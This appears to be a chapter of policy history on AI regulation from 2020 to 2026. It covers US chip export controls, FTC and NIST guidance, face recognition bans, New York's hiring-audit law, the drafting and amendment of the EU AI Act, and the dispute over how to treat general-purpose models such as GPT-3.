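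In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its list of restricted companies. The department would normally refuse licences for equipment that SMIC needed specifically for its most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had already held back the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

Officials justified these restrictions mainly by the threat from Huawei's networks and by SMIC's links to the Chinese military. They were not trying to limit the training of language models, but the restrictions mattered for it because training time depends on chips:

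T = C / (n × p × u)

T is the training time in seconds, C the training compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer with 1,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, which came out in 2020 and have a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could have repeated the training in about 29 days at 40 percent of that speed. With chips a quarter as fast, the developer would have needed either 4,000 of them or almost four months.

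On 7 October 2022 the United States extended the method it had used against Huawei to all of China. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes how the new controls stopped sales to China of the A100, its successor the H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment, including some foreign products made with American technology. The 2020 restrictions had given officials a working legal tool and some experience of how foreign manufacturers would respond.

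Whether the controls worked as intended is still disputed. AEI, a Washington think tank, credits the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines with keeping Chinese laboratories short of compute, but Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, told Congress that the controls on chipmaking equipment had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* explains one gap, which is that companies restricted by name can hide behind other companies. Critics also worry that controls push China to make its own equipment, but CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China had this ambition long before the restrictions.

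The controls were still expanding in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that, from 19 November, exporters needed licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been able to use such data centres to train models without importing the chips. Export law had thus become the government's main control over training compute, but it restricted only foreigners' access and did not limit how many chips an American laboratory could buy and use.

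### Warnings, a framework and a bill of rights

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held that much of the law it needed already existed. On 19 April 2021 it published a post by one of its lawyers, Elisa Jillson, on three statutes it could use against harmful AI. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, which Jillson said would include the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when an algorithm denies someone a job, housing, credit or insurance, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending.

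Jillson's warning applied to developers as well as their customers. In her example, a developer that promises employers "100% unbiased hiring decisions" could face a deception case if it built the tool with data that lacks racial or gender diversity. A deception case against OpenAI would have been harder to bring because the company had publicly described GPT-3's biases. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A general model that had not yet hurt anyone would probably not have counted as unfair.

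In January 2021, the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had trained on users' data. However, three days after Jillson's post, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route through the courts to recover consumers' money.

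The FTC eventually used its general powers to investigate frontier developers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

NIST's job was to describe good practice. The National AI Initiative Act gave it two years to work with companies and other organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework". NIST asked for comments in July 2021 and published the first version in January 2023. An organisation that follows the framework sets up rules and responsibilities, identifies the risks of an AI system where it is used, measures them, and decides what to do about the most serious.

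Grotto told Stanford HAI that most of the 500 largest American companies had adopted NIST's earlier voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Andrew Burt, a lawyer, told AIwire (2023) that he expected the AI framework to set the standard too. He saw its voluntary status as part of its appeal, though it also meant that developers could legally ignore the framework.

Some legislators have since given the framework more force. Fryc describes in *Incentives or Obligations?* how states direct companies to voluntary standards such as NIST's. In Texas, for example, a company that follows NIST's guidance on generative AI can use this as a defence under the state's AI law. Federal agencies may also have to follow the framework if Congress passes Representative Ted Lieu's House bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026).

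On 8 October 2021, Eric Lander, director of the White House's science office, and his deputy Alondra Nelson called in *Wired* for a "bill of rights" for a world of AI. They suggested a right to know when AI influences a decision, protection from unaudited systems and from constant surveillance, and a way to seek redress. Their office could not enact these rights itself, but they thought the government might refuse to buy products that violated them or pass new laws. Their examples were hiring tools, medical software and face recognition.

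The office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* a year later. It set out five nonbinding principles, including safe and effective systems and access to a human alternative. The Trump administration took it off the White House website in January 2025, and Congress never turned it into law.

### Face recognition bans and New York's hiring law

Cities and states were more willing to set binding rules. Face recognition was an obvious target after Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 because of a false match. In June 2020, Boston banned its city government from using the technology. In September, Portland, Oregon, banned its use by city departments and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue the business for at least $1,000 a day.

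Face recognition bans were fairly easy to write, but police found ways around them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run at least five face searches since the city's ban, and that Austin police had received the results of at least 13. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and loosened it in 2022. The *Post* later found that officers there had secretly relied on live face recognition from a private camera network. Virginia prohibited most use by local police in 2021, then allowed it under certain conditions a year later. Portland's ban on private use remains in its city code.

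In November 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines starting at $500.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but New York set no minimum. An employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although anyone who wanted to sue could use the published result as evidence.

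For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright of Cornell and his colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision, and employers can decide for themselves whether their tools do so. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

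The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The law was still in force in 2026, and the department had promised to improve.

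Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies. Vendors and the developers of the underlying models don't have to get an audit, though a vendor may pay for one to attract customers. If a recruiter had used GPT-3 to rank applicants, the recruiter would have needed an audit but would have had no right to OpenAI's help with it.

### Was existing law enough?

Defenders of existing law had a good argument where AI did something people had done before. It was already illegal to refuse someone a loan or a job because of race, and a court could apply that rule without defining AI. General laws also survive changes in technology, while legislators writing a special law must guess what will matter. Michael Sellitto, Grotto's fellow interviewee, worried that badly written rules would leave no room for innovation, and noted that regulation often favours large, established companies. New York's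 experience gives this side some support, since the city wrote a special law on hiring and at first hardly enforced it.

However, a general law is only useful if someone can detect violations. A rejected applicant may not know that a program made the decision, and usually can't compare the result with other people's. New York's audits and the federal inventories were introduced for this reason. Better enforcement might have closed much of this gap without new duties for developers.

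Existing law applied much less to general models before anyone had used them to cause harm. No statute required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, tell the government about a large training run or report a serious incident during development. The FTC could investigate after a complaint or a misleading promise, but it could not approve or refuse a release. This gap did limited damage in 2021 because GPT-3 was not very dangerous, but Congress has still not filled it.

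President Biden tried to fill part of the regulatory gap by executive order in October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the next binding rules came from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It also provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and incident reports from 1 January 2027. A similar law in Illinois takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

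In 2021 Grotto doubted that AI rules could single out the biggest companies, as banking rules do, because small ones could also have a huge impact. The states have nevertheless used size as their test. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. GPT-3 took about one three-hundredth of that compute, so SB 53 would not have applied to it even if California had passed the law in 2021. OpenAI's revenue that year was also far below the $500 million threshold.

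## The European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021

On 21 April 2021, two days after the FTC's post on using existing laws against harmful AI, the European Commission proposed a new law specifically for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply directly in every EU country once the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had agreed on a text. The proposal covered AI across sectors, but nearly all of its duties concerned a limited list of uses.

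The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It dropped the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use.

An internal review, as well as the pandemic, probably delayed the draft law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's evidence for new laws, discussed the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) on 16 December 2020 and then gave a negative opinion. It approved a revised version on 21 March 2021, ten days before the Commission's revised deadline for the draft law.

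### What Parliament had asked for

The European Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and von der Leyen had promised to answer such requests with legislation. On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, liability and intellectual property.

The ethics resolution passed by 559 votes to 44 and came with a complete draft regulation. The draft would have required high-risk AI to meet rules on human oversight, safety, transparency, bias, privacy, and effects on society and the environment. An annex listed risky sectors, such as employment, finance and defence, and risky uses, such as recruitment, grading students, granting loans and political campaigning. National authorities would have assessed high-risk systems, and a developer could have applied for a European certificate of ethical compliance. Anyone harmed by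 a breach would have had a right to redress. Only public authorities could have used remote biometric identification in public places, and only for reasons of substantial public interest.

In the liability resolution, Parliament kept Axel Voss's plan for no-fault liability but cut his proposed compensation limits to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The resolution on intellectual property opposed giving AI systems legal personality.

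The Commission adopted much of Parliament's ethics resolution. *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Commission policy paper issued with the draft, notes in a footnote that Parliament had also put recruitment and credit checks on its high-risk list. But the Commission left out political campaigning and defence, gave people no new right to redress, and moved environmental aims into the voluntary codes. It kept liability for a separate law. Parliament's text would probably have done little more about GPT-3 than the Commission's draft, because it also classified risk by sector and use.

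### The definition and the four bans

The Commission defined an AI system as software that was built with at least one technique listed in Annex I and that could pursue goals set by people and produce outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influenced its surroundings. The listed techniques included machine learning, systems based on logical rules, and statistical methods. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

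GPT-3 met both conditions. The Commission included "content" in its definition more than two years before the OECD did. But duties under the draft depended on a system's intended use, not just on whether it counted as an AI system.

Companies outside the EU had to comply if they sold AI systems there or if anyone used the output there. The draft exempted systems developed or used only for military purposes. It banned four practices:

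- distorting people's behaviour with techniques they cannot consciously perceive, in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the age or disability of a vulnerable group, with the same likely result;
- scoring people's trustworthiness on behalf of public authorities, if the score led to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- using live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

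Each ban was narrow. The ban on manipulation covered only practices that caused physical or psychological harm, so it did not necessarily cover an app that manipulated people into wasting their savings. Under the ban on social scoring, a private company could still score its customers as long as it did not do so for a public authority. The ban on biometric identification did not apply to shops or to police searching recorded footage.

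Police could use live identification to look for a missing child or other specific victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain crimes that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. They would need permission from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they could ask for it later. Each country would have to pass its own law before its police could use these exceptions.

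### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the proposal, an AI system was high-risk if it was a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law required an outside body to check that product before sale. Software that stops a lift between floors could qualify, as could a program that looks for tumours in scans. The list of products also included machinery, toys and radio equipment. Cars and aircraft had their own approval systems, and the Commission would take the AI requirements into account when it next updated those rules.

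Other systems were high-risk if the provider intended them for a use listed in Annex III. The Commission grouped these uses into eight areas.

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admitting and assessing students |
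| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, assigning tasks and monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit and dispatching emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predicting offences, detecting lies and evaluating evidence |
| Migration and borders | Assessing travellers' risks, checking documents and examining asylum claims |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

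Despite its name, the last area included no uses connected with elections. The Commission said it had chosen uses that had already caused harm or were likely to do so soon. This made the list easy to defend but a poor guide to what a new kind of AI might do.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and everything else

The proposal required disclosure for a few kinds of AI system, whether or not they were high-risk. Providers had to design chatbots so that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. Anyone who used a system to read people's emotions or categorise them by their faces or bodies had to tell them that it was in use, with an exception for some police work. Anyone who made a deepfake had to disclose that it was artificial, unless the law authorised the use to fight crime or disclosure would interfere with free expression or art.

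The deepfake rule required labels on fake images, audio and video, but not on text, so a propagandist could have published a false news story written by GPT-3 without a label. The rule applied to the "user" of the system, a term that excluded people acting privately, so someone who made a fake video of a neighbour as a joke would not have had to label it.

The proposal created no new duties for any other AI, including spam filters, video games and invoicing software. The Commission and member states would encourage providers to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, through codes of conduct that companies could write themselves.

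### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company trains a program on old job applications. The program reads new CVs, scores each applicant and lists the highest scorers first. The company plans to sell it to a supermarket chain.

The program uses machine learning and produces recommendations, so it is an AI system. None of the four bans covers it. Annex III lists systems for "screening or filtering applications", so the program is high-risk. The software company is the provider and the supermarket is the user. Before the sale, the company must meet the following requirements.

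| Requirement | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify likely harms, including from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, test the program, and repeat this throughout its life |
| Data quality | Use relevant and representative applications, check them for bias and fill gaps |
| Documentation | Record the program's purpose, design, data and test results, and any ready-trained system bought from others |
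| Logging | Make the program record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened |
| Instructions | Tell the supermarket how accurate the program is, how it performs for different groups and when it may fail |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or reverse a ranking and stop the program |
| Accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and resist attacks, such as hidden text in a CV |
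| Quality management | Put procedures for all of this in writing and make named managers responsible |

The most ambitious requirement was that data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large collection of job applications meets. If the supermarket's past managers preferred men, a program trained on perfectly accurate records could still learn to prefer men, so the check for bias would matter more than the check for errors.

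The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It checks that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, that its documentation shows the program meets the requirements that apply to it, and that it designed and will monitor the program as the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the program in a public EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years.

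After the sale, the supermarket must follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep any logs it controls. If it finds a serious malfunction, it must stop using the program and tell the company, which must report to the authorities any breach of fundamental rights obligations. A major change to the program requires a new assessment. If the supermarket uses the scores to choose whom to dismiss, it changes the program's purpose and takes over the company's duties as provider.

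The draft gave the rejected applicant the smallest part in this process. It did not require anyone to tell her that a program had ranked her, since the chatbot rule covered only systems that interacted with people, and it gave her no right to complain to the authority that enforced the act. She could still use data protection or discrimination law, and a regulator could demand the company's documents, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

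The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total, €9,000 to €14,500, is about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A user such as the supermarket might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The maximum fine depended on the breach:

- €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice or a breach of the data requirements;
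- €20 million or 4 percent for most other breaches;
- €10 million or 2 percent for giving false or misleading information to authorities or outside assessors.

For companies, the higher of the two amounts applied. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €60 million for biased training data. One with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €30 million, equal to three years of its revenue, although authorities had to consider the company's size when setting the fine.

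### Why intended purpose mattered so much

Nearly every step in this example depends on what the software company says its program is for. The draft defined "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose determined whether the program was on the list, which applications counted as representative data, and what tests it had to pass. The Commission also defined a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

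If the company had sold the same software to sort customers' letters by urgency, it would have had none of the high-risk duties. It could not have avoided them by advertising the program to recruiters and excluding recruitment in the small print, because the advertising was also evidence of the program's purpose. But if the company really had sold the program as a letter sorter and the supermarket had used it on CVs, the supermarket would probably have become the provider and had to document a program it had not built.

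The requirement to consider foreseeable misuse applied only to systems already classified as high-risk, so it did not close this gap. A model sold without a particular purpose, such as GPT-3, seemed to fall outside the high-risk list. EU governments began to discuss this issue later in 2021.

The Commission had sensible reasons for basing its rules on a system's intended purpose. EU product safety law also does this, and it is hard to test whether a system is accurate enough without knowing its task. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting letters may be unacceptable for rejecting applicants. The Commission also wanted to leave most software alone, and purpose was a simple way to decide which software to regulate. The approach works best when one company makes a product for one job, as most of the companies that officials had in mind did.

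The proposal let the Commission add uses to Annex III, which it would review every year. Any system added had to be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the systems already listed. The Commission would consider how widely people used the system, whether it had already caused harm, how many people it could affect, and whether they could avoid or reverse the result. Parliament or the Council could block an addition within three months.

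The Commission could thus have added software that watches students for cheating, because education was already an area. It could probably have added health insurance pricing as an essential service. It could not have added a ninth area, such as social media feeds or political advertising, without a new law. It also could not have used the power to regulate a model because of its abilities or training compute, since the first condition required an intended use. The power did not let the Commission remove a use that turned out to be harmless.

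### Objections to biometric surveillance

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported in June that some organisations objected to the draft's exceptions for public security, while others thought the Commission was doing too little to support innovation.

The most authoritative criticism came that month in a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They called for a general ban on AI that recognises people in public places by their faces, walk, voice or other features, regardless of who uses it or why. They also wanted bans on using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, sex or political orientation, on social scoring by private companies, and on nearly all emotion recognition.

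The regulators' main argument was that a system has to scan everyone who walks through a railway station to find one suspect there. A large city always has some suspects the police want to find, so an exception for suspects could justify leaving the cameras on permanently. The regulators also saw little reason to treat live and recorded footage so differently, because a search of last week's recordings can reveal who attended a protest.

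The Commission defended its proposal by pointing to its safeguards. Police could use remote identification only for a specific purpose, within limits on time and place, and with permission for each use. All remote identification systems, including those for recorded footage, would be classed as high-risk, and two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Data protection law would continue to restrict private companies. The Commission also argued that a complete ban would prevent police from using these systems to look for a kidnapped child.

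The case of a kidnapped child is a strong argument for an exception, but a weaker argument for the much broader exception for suspects. In a separate resolution on criminal law in October 2021, Parliament sided with the regulators and called for a ban on automated recognition in public places. The final law kept all three exceptions but tightened them somewhat.

### Objections to cost and breadth

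Industry groups thought the proposal's definition of AI was too wide. Since Annex I included statistical methods and search techniques, it could cover software not previously called AI. A simple formula for scoring loan applicants might have counted as high-risk. The Commission replied that the definition alone imposed no obligations, and Stanford HAI described the approach as a hybrid of a broad definition and specific uses. A narrow definition would also have let a company escape the rules by replacing machine learning with an older method that discriminated just as much.

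In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of much technology regulation, estimated that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small company with a high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the think tank had misread their work. They said it had taken the extra cost for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements and applied it far too widely, even though most AI would not be high-risk.

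Much of the difference for a small company came from the quality management system. The cost study estimated that building one from scratch would cost roughly €193,000 to €330,000, which the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 did not include. A start-up that sold only a CV-ranking tool could not spread this cost over many products, as a large software company with an existing system could. For the start-up, the critics' figure may therefore have been closer, even though their total for Europe was much too high. The Commission offered small companies lower assessment fees, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes), and requirements in proportion to their size.

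### Objections to self-assessment

Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights objected that companies would check their own high-risk systems. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool would decide whether its bias tests were good enough, even though it would lose money if they were not. Even a company selling face identification systems could avoid an outside check if it fully followed approved technical standards. The data protection authorities agreed and asked for outside checks of high-risk systems in general.

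The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to a related problem in July 2021. The draft required "appropriate" accuracy but didn't say how accurate a recruitment tool must be. European standards bodies would fill in such details, and a provider that followed their standards would be presumed to comply. These bodies are private organisations in which companies have more staff and experience than groups representing workers or consumers, so a technical committee could end up deciding what discrimination is acceptable.

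The Commission argued that there were not yet enough qualified auditors. It added that a company would need complete documents, which an authority could inspect at any time, and it reserved the power to require outside checks later. In the consultation on the White Paper, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement had preferred self-assessment with later checks by authorities, though support was especially strong among business associations.

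The shortage of auditors was real, but it made the authorities' work more important, and the Commission estimated that each country would need only one to 25 full-time staff, with ten more at EU level. Requiring outside audits would not have fully solved the problem either. New York later required them for hiring tools, but employers could avoid them by deciding that the law did not apply.

In November 2021 more than 100 organisations issued a joint statement focused on the people affected by AI systems. They asked that users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights before deploying them, and that individuals have a right to complain. These measures would have helped an applicant rejected by such a system more directly than another inspection of the software company's files.

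### From the draft to the law

The draft was still at an early stage at the end of 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* briefing named Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as the member leading Parliament's work on it, with a draft report still to come. The Council of the EU received written comments from 18 governments in the autumn. Its first compromise text, dated 29 November, covered only the first seven articles and three annexes. It narrowed the definition of AI and extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

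Parliament and the Council agreed on the law in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final law kept the two routes to high-risk status, the eight areas, and self-assessment for most of them. The Commission may now remove uses from Annex III as well as add them, but it still cannot create a new area by itself.

| Rule | Draft of 2021 | Law of 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
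|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for private companies too | Unchanged |
| Errors in training data | None allowed | As few as possible | Unchanged |
| Top fine for a banned practice | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% | Unchanged |
| Top fine for most other breaches | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 3% | Unchanged |
| Start for Annex III systems | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
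| Start for regulated products | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law also replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. The new definition probably excludes simple formulas such as the one Ofqual used for exam grades. For small companies, the lower of the two maximum fines now applies.

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk status if it does only a minor task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants remains high-risk. Once the duties apply, an employer will have to tell applicants that it is using such a tool, and applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the decision. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach. Public bodies and some private ones, such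 as banks that score credit, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but a supermarket that uses AI to hire staff generally will not.

The duties have not started yet. Standards bodies had fallen behind, so companies still lacked the technical detail they needed. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the high-risk rules only when standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies could plan for. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have begun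 to apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed requirements as well as dates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page lists simpler documentation for smaller companies and a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The regulation also narrowed the product route. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that machinery left the full high-risk regime and that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines.

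The new date for Annex III systems, 2 December 2027, is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarified the grace period for systems already on the market. If the software company starts selling its ranking tool to private employers before that date and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk duties may never apply to the tool.

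## The dispute over general-purpose AI in the EU, August 2021 onwards

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 tied most duties to a system's intended purpose. GPT-3 could write advertisements, answer medical questions and sort job applications, but OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these tasks. In August 2021, researchers and campaigners asked the EU to decide who was responsible for such models. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between EU governments, proposed to exempt general-purpose AI systems, which can do many tasks and have no single stated use. France then took over the chair and, less than six months later, proposed to regulate them. Lawmakers dealt with general models more directly in this dispute than in any other debate of 2020 and 2021.

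### One model and two companies

On 10 August 2021, six researchers from Cambridge and Valencia published their comments on the draft in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They described a company that fine-tunes a general language model for decisions in law or healthcare. Fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on specialist material. They found it unclear whether this company or the model's developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

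Suppose a small company fine-tunes GPT-3 on old judgments and sells it to courts as a tool that reads case files and suggests how the law applies. AI that helps judges apply the law was on the Commission's high-risk list, so somebody would have to check the training data, document how the tool worked, test its accuracy and declare that it met the requirements.

The small company chose what the tool would be used for and can test the tool on past cases, but it knows much less about the underlying model. OpenAI selected the training text, set the parameters and kept the model on its own computers. If the tool favours landlords over tenants, the company can't easily tell whether the bias comes from its own few thousand judgments or from the hundreds of billions of words in OpenAI's original training text. The company could replace the judgments, but only OpenAI could retrain GPT-3 from scratch.

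A company that adapted the model to suggest diagnoses would have the same trouble. Its tool would usually count as a medical device, and a hospital would want to know which medical sources the model had been trained on.

Under the draft, the small company would probably have been the provider of the court tool, since it sold the tool under its own name. But OpenAI also sold GPT-3 under its own name. Whether OpenAI also had high-risk duties depended on GPT-3's intended purpose, and the draft had no rule for a system with hundreds of purposes or none. Clarke and colleagues warned that this could create loopholes. The most obvious is that each company treats compliance as the other's job. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) later compared fitting these systems into the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

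### Two requests to the Commission

Clarke and colleagues supported the draft and its risk-based approach. Their only request on general models was that the Commission work out how to regulate high-risk uses before such systems became more dominant in the market. They did not propose how to divide the duties.

They also asked for the Commission to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list, as well as systems that could harm society without clearly harming any individual. Their example was a digital assistant that gives people financial, legal or medical advice, or steers them towards certain products or ideologies. This description, written 15 months before ChatGPT was released, fits a modern chatbot well. Such an assistant fell under none of the eight areas on the list.

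They also asked for an EU database of AI incidents, a way for users to complain directly to the authorities, and more public money for monitoring AI. Providers had to enter a fixed list of facts in the public database of high-risk systems, and Clarke and colleagues wanted the Commission to have the power to update that list. They suggested it might add a model's parameter count and the computing resources used to train it. The EU later made training compute its main test for the most powerful models.

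Six days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). The institute expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3, so it asked for "a complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses" and of foreseeable misuses. It also wanted AI that did the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers to follow the same professional standards as they did.

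Its evidence included the finding that GPT-3 often completed sentences about Muslims with words about bombs, shooting and murder, a bias that did not depend on any one use. The institute was also concerned about harms too small to notice in any one person. Targeted political messages, for example, might barely affect a single voter and still change an election.

The institute's proposal went further than the Cambridge group's, since a complete assessment would have placed a heavy obligation on the developer. It is hard to see where such an assessment would end, because GPT-3 could continue almost any text. A reader who summarised the paper in *Literature note on Future of Life* reasonably wanted more detail on how the assessment would work. A developer could still have tested for the most likely and most serious misuses, which is closer to what the final law requires.

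### The Slovenian text

The presidency of the Council rotates every six months, and the country that holds it drafts compromise texts for the other governments to discuss. Slovenia's draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), added a chapter on general-purpose AI with a single article, 52a.

Under the first paragraph of Article 52a, selling or using general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only, make those systems subject to the provisions" of the act. Slovenia reasoned in Recital 70a, part of the explanatory introduction, that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", and it wrote the same rule into the legal definition of intended purpose. A system without an intended purpose could not match any use on the high-risk list. Slovenia had answered the Cambridge group's question in the developer's favour,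 whether the developer charged for the model or gave it away.

Duties still arose further down the chain. There were three ways for a company to become the provider, with all the duties that followed:

- It sold a general-purpose system under its own name for a purpose that the act regulated.
- It built a general-purpose system into a regulated AI system, with or without changing it.
- It used a general-purpose system itself for a regulated purpose.

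The small company with the court tool would have been the provider under either of the first two rules. The third, harsher rule would have made a supermarket the provider of a recruitment system if its personnel manager had pasted CVs into GPT-3 and asked for a ranking. The supermarket would then have had to document a model it had never seen.

Recital 70a did state that developers should cooperate with such companies "as appropriate". But Article 52a contained no matching duty, and recitals only help courts interpret a law. The small company could have asked OpenAI for information about the training data, but this text gave it no right to an answer.

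The same draft mentioned generative AI by name, a year before ChatGPT. Recital 6 listed content as a possible output of an AI system, with the example of "generative AI systems (such as text, video or images)", and the new definition of an AI system also used the term. GPT-3 would therefore have counted as an AI system because it generated text, but the duties would not have applied to it because it could generate text for any purpose.

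The exemption was therefore a deliberate choice by people who knew that such software existed. They may still have been thinking of modest systems, such as speech recognisers, which would have given them little reason to worry about an exemption. The draft's articles did not define a general-purpose system, and Recital 70a gave only examples: recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, later pointed out that definitions of this kind also covered many ordinary models sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, such as programs that detect objects in pictures.

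Slovenia also clarified that the act would not apply to systems built solely for scientific research, or to research and development that did not put a system on the market or into service. This clause became important for general-purpose models in 2026, though in 2021 it did not specifically concern them.

### Who should have the duties?

The best argument for the exemption is that risk depends heavily on use. OpenAI could not know whether a customer would use GPT-3 to advise judges or to write recipes. Only the customer could decide how accurate the tool had to be and who should supervise it. Similarly, a steelmaker does not certify every bridge that contains its steel. OpenAI made a related argument to EU officials in a September 2022 paper, which *Time* magazine published the following year. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it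 in high-risk ways.

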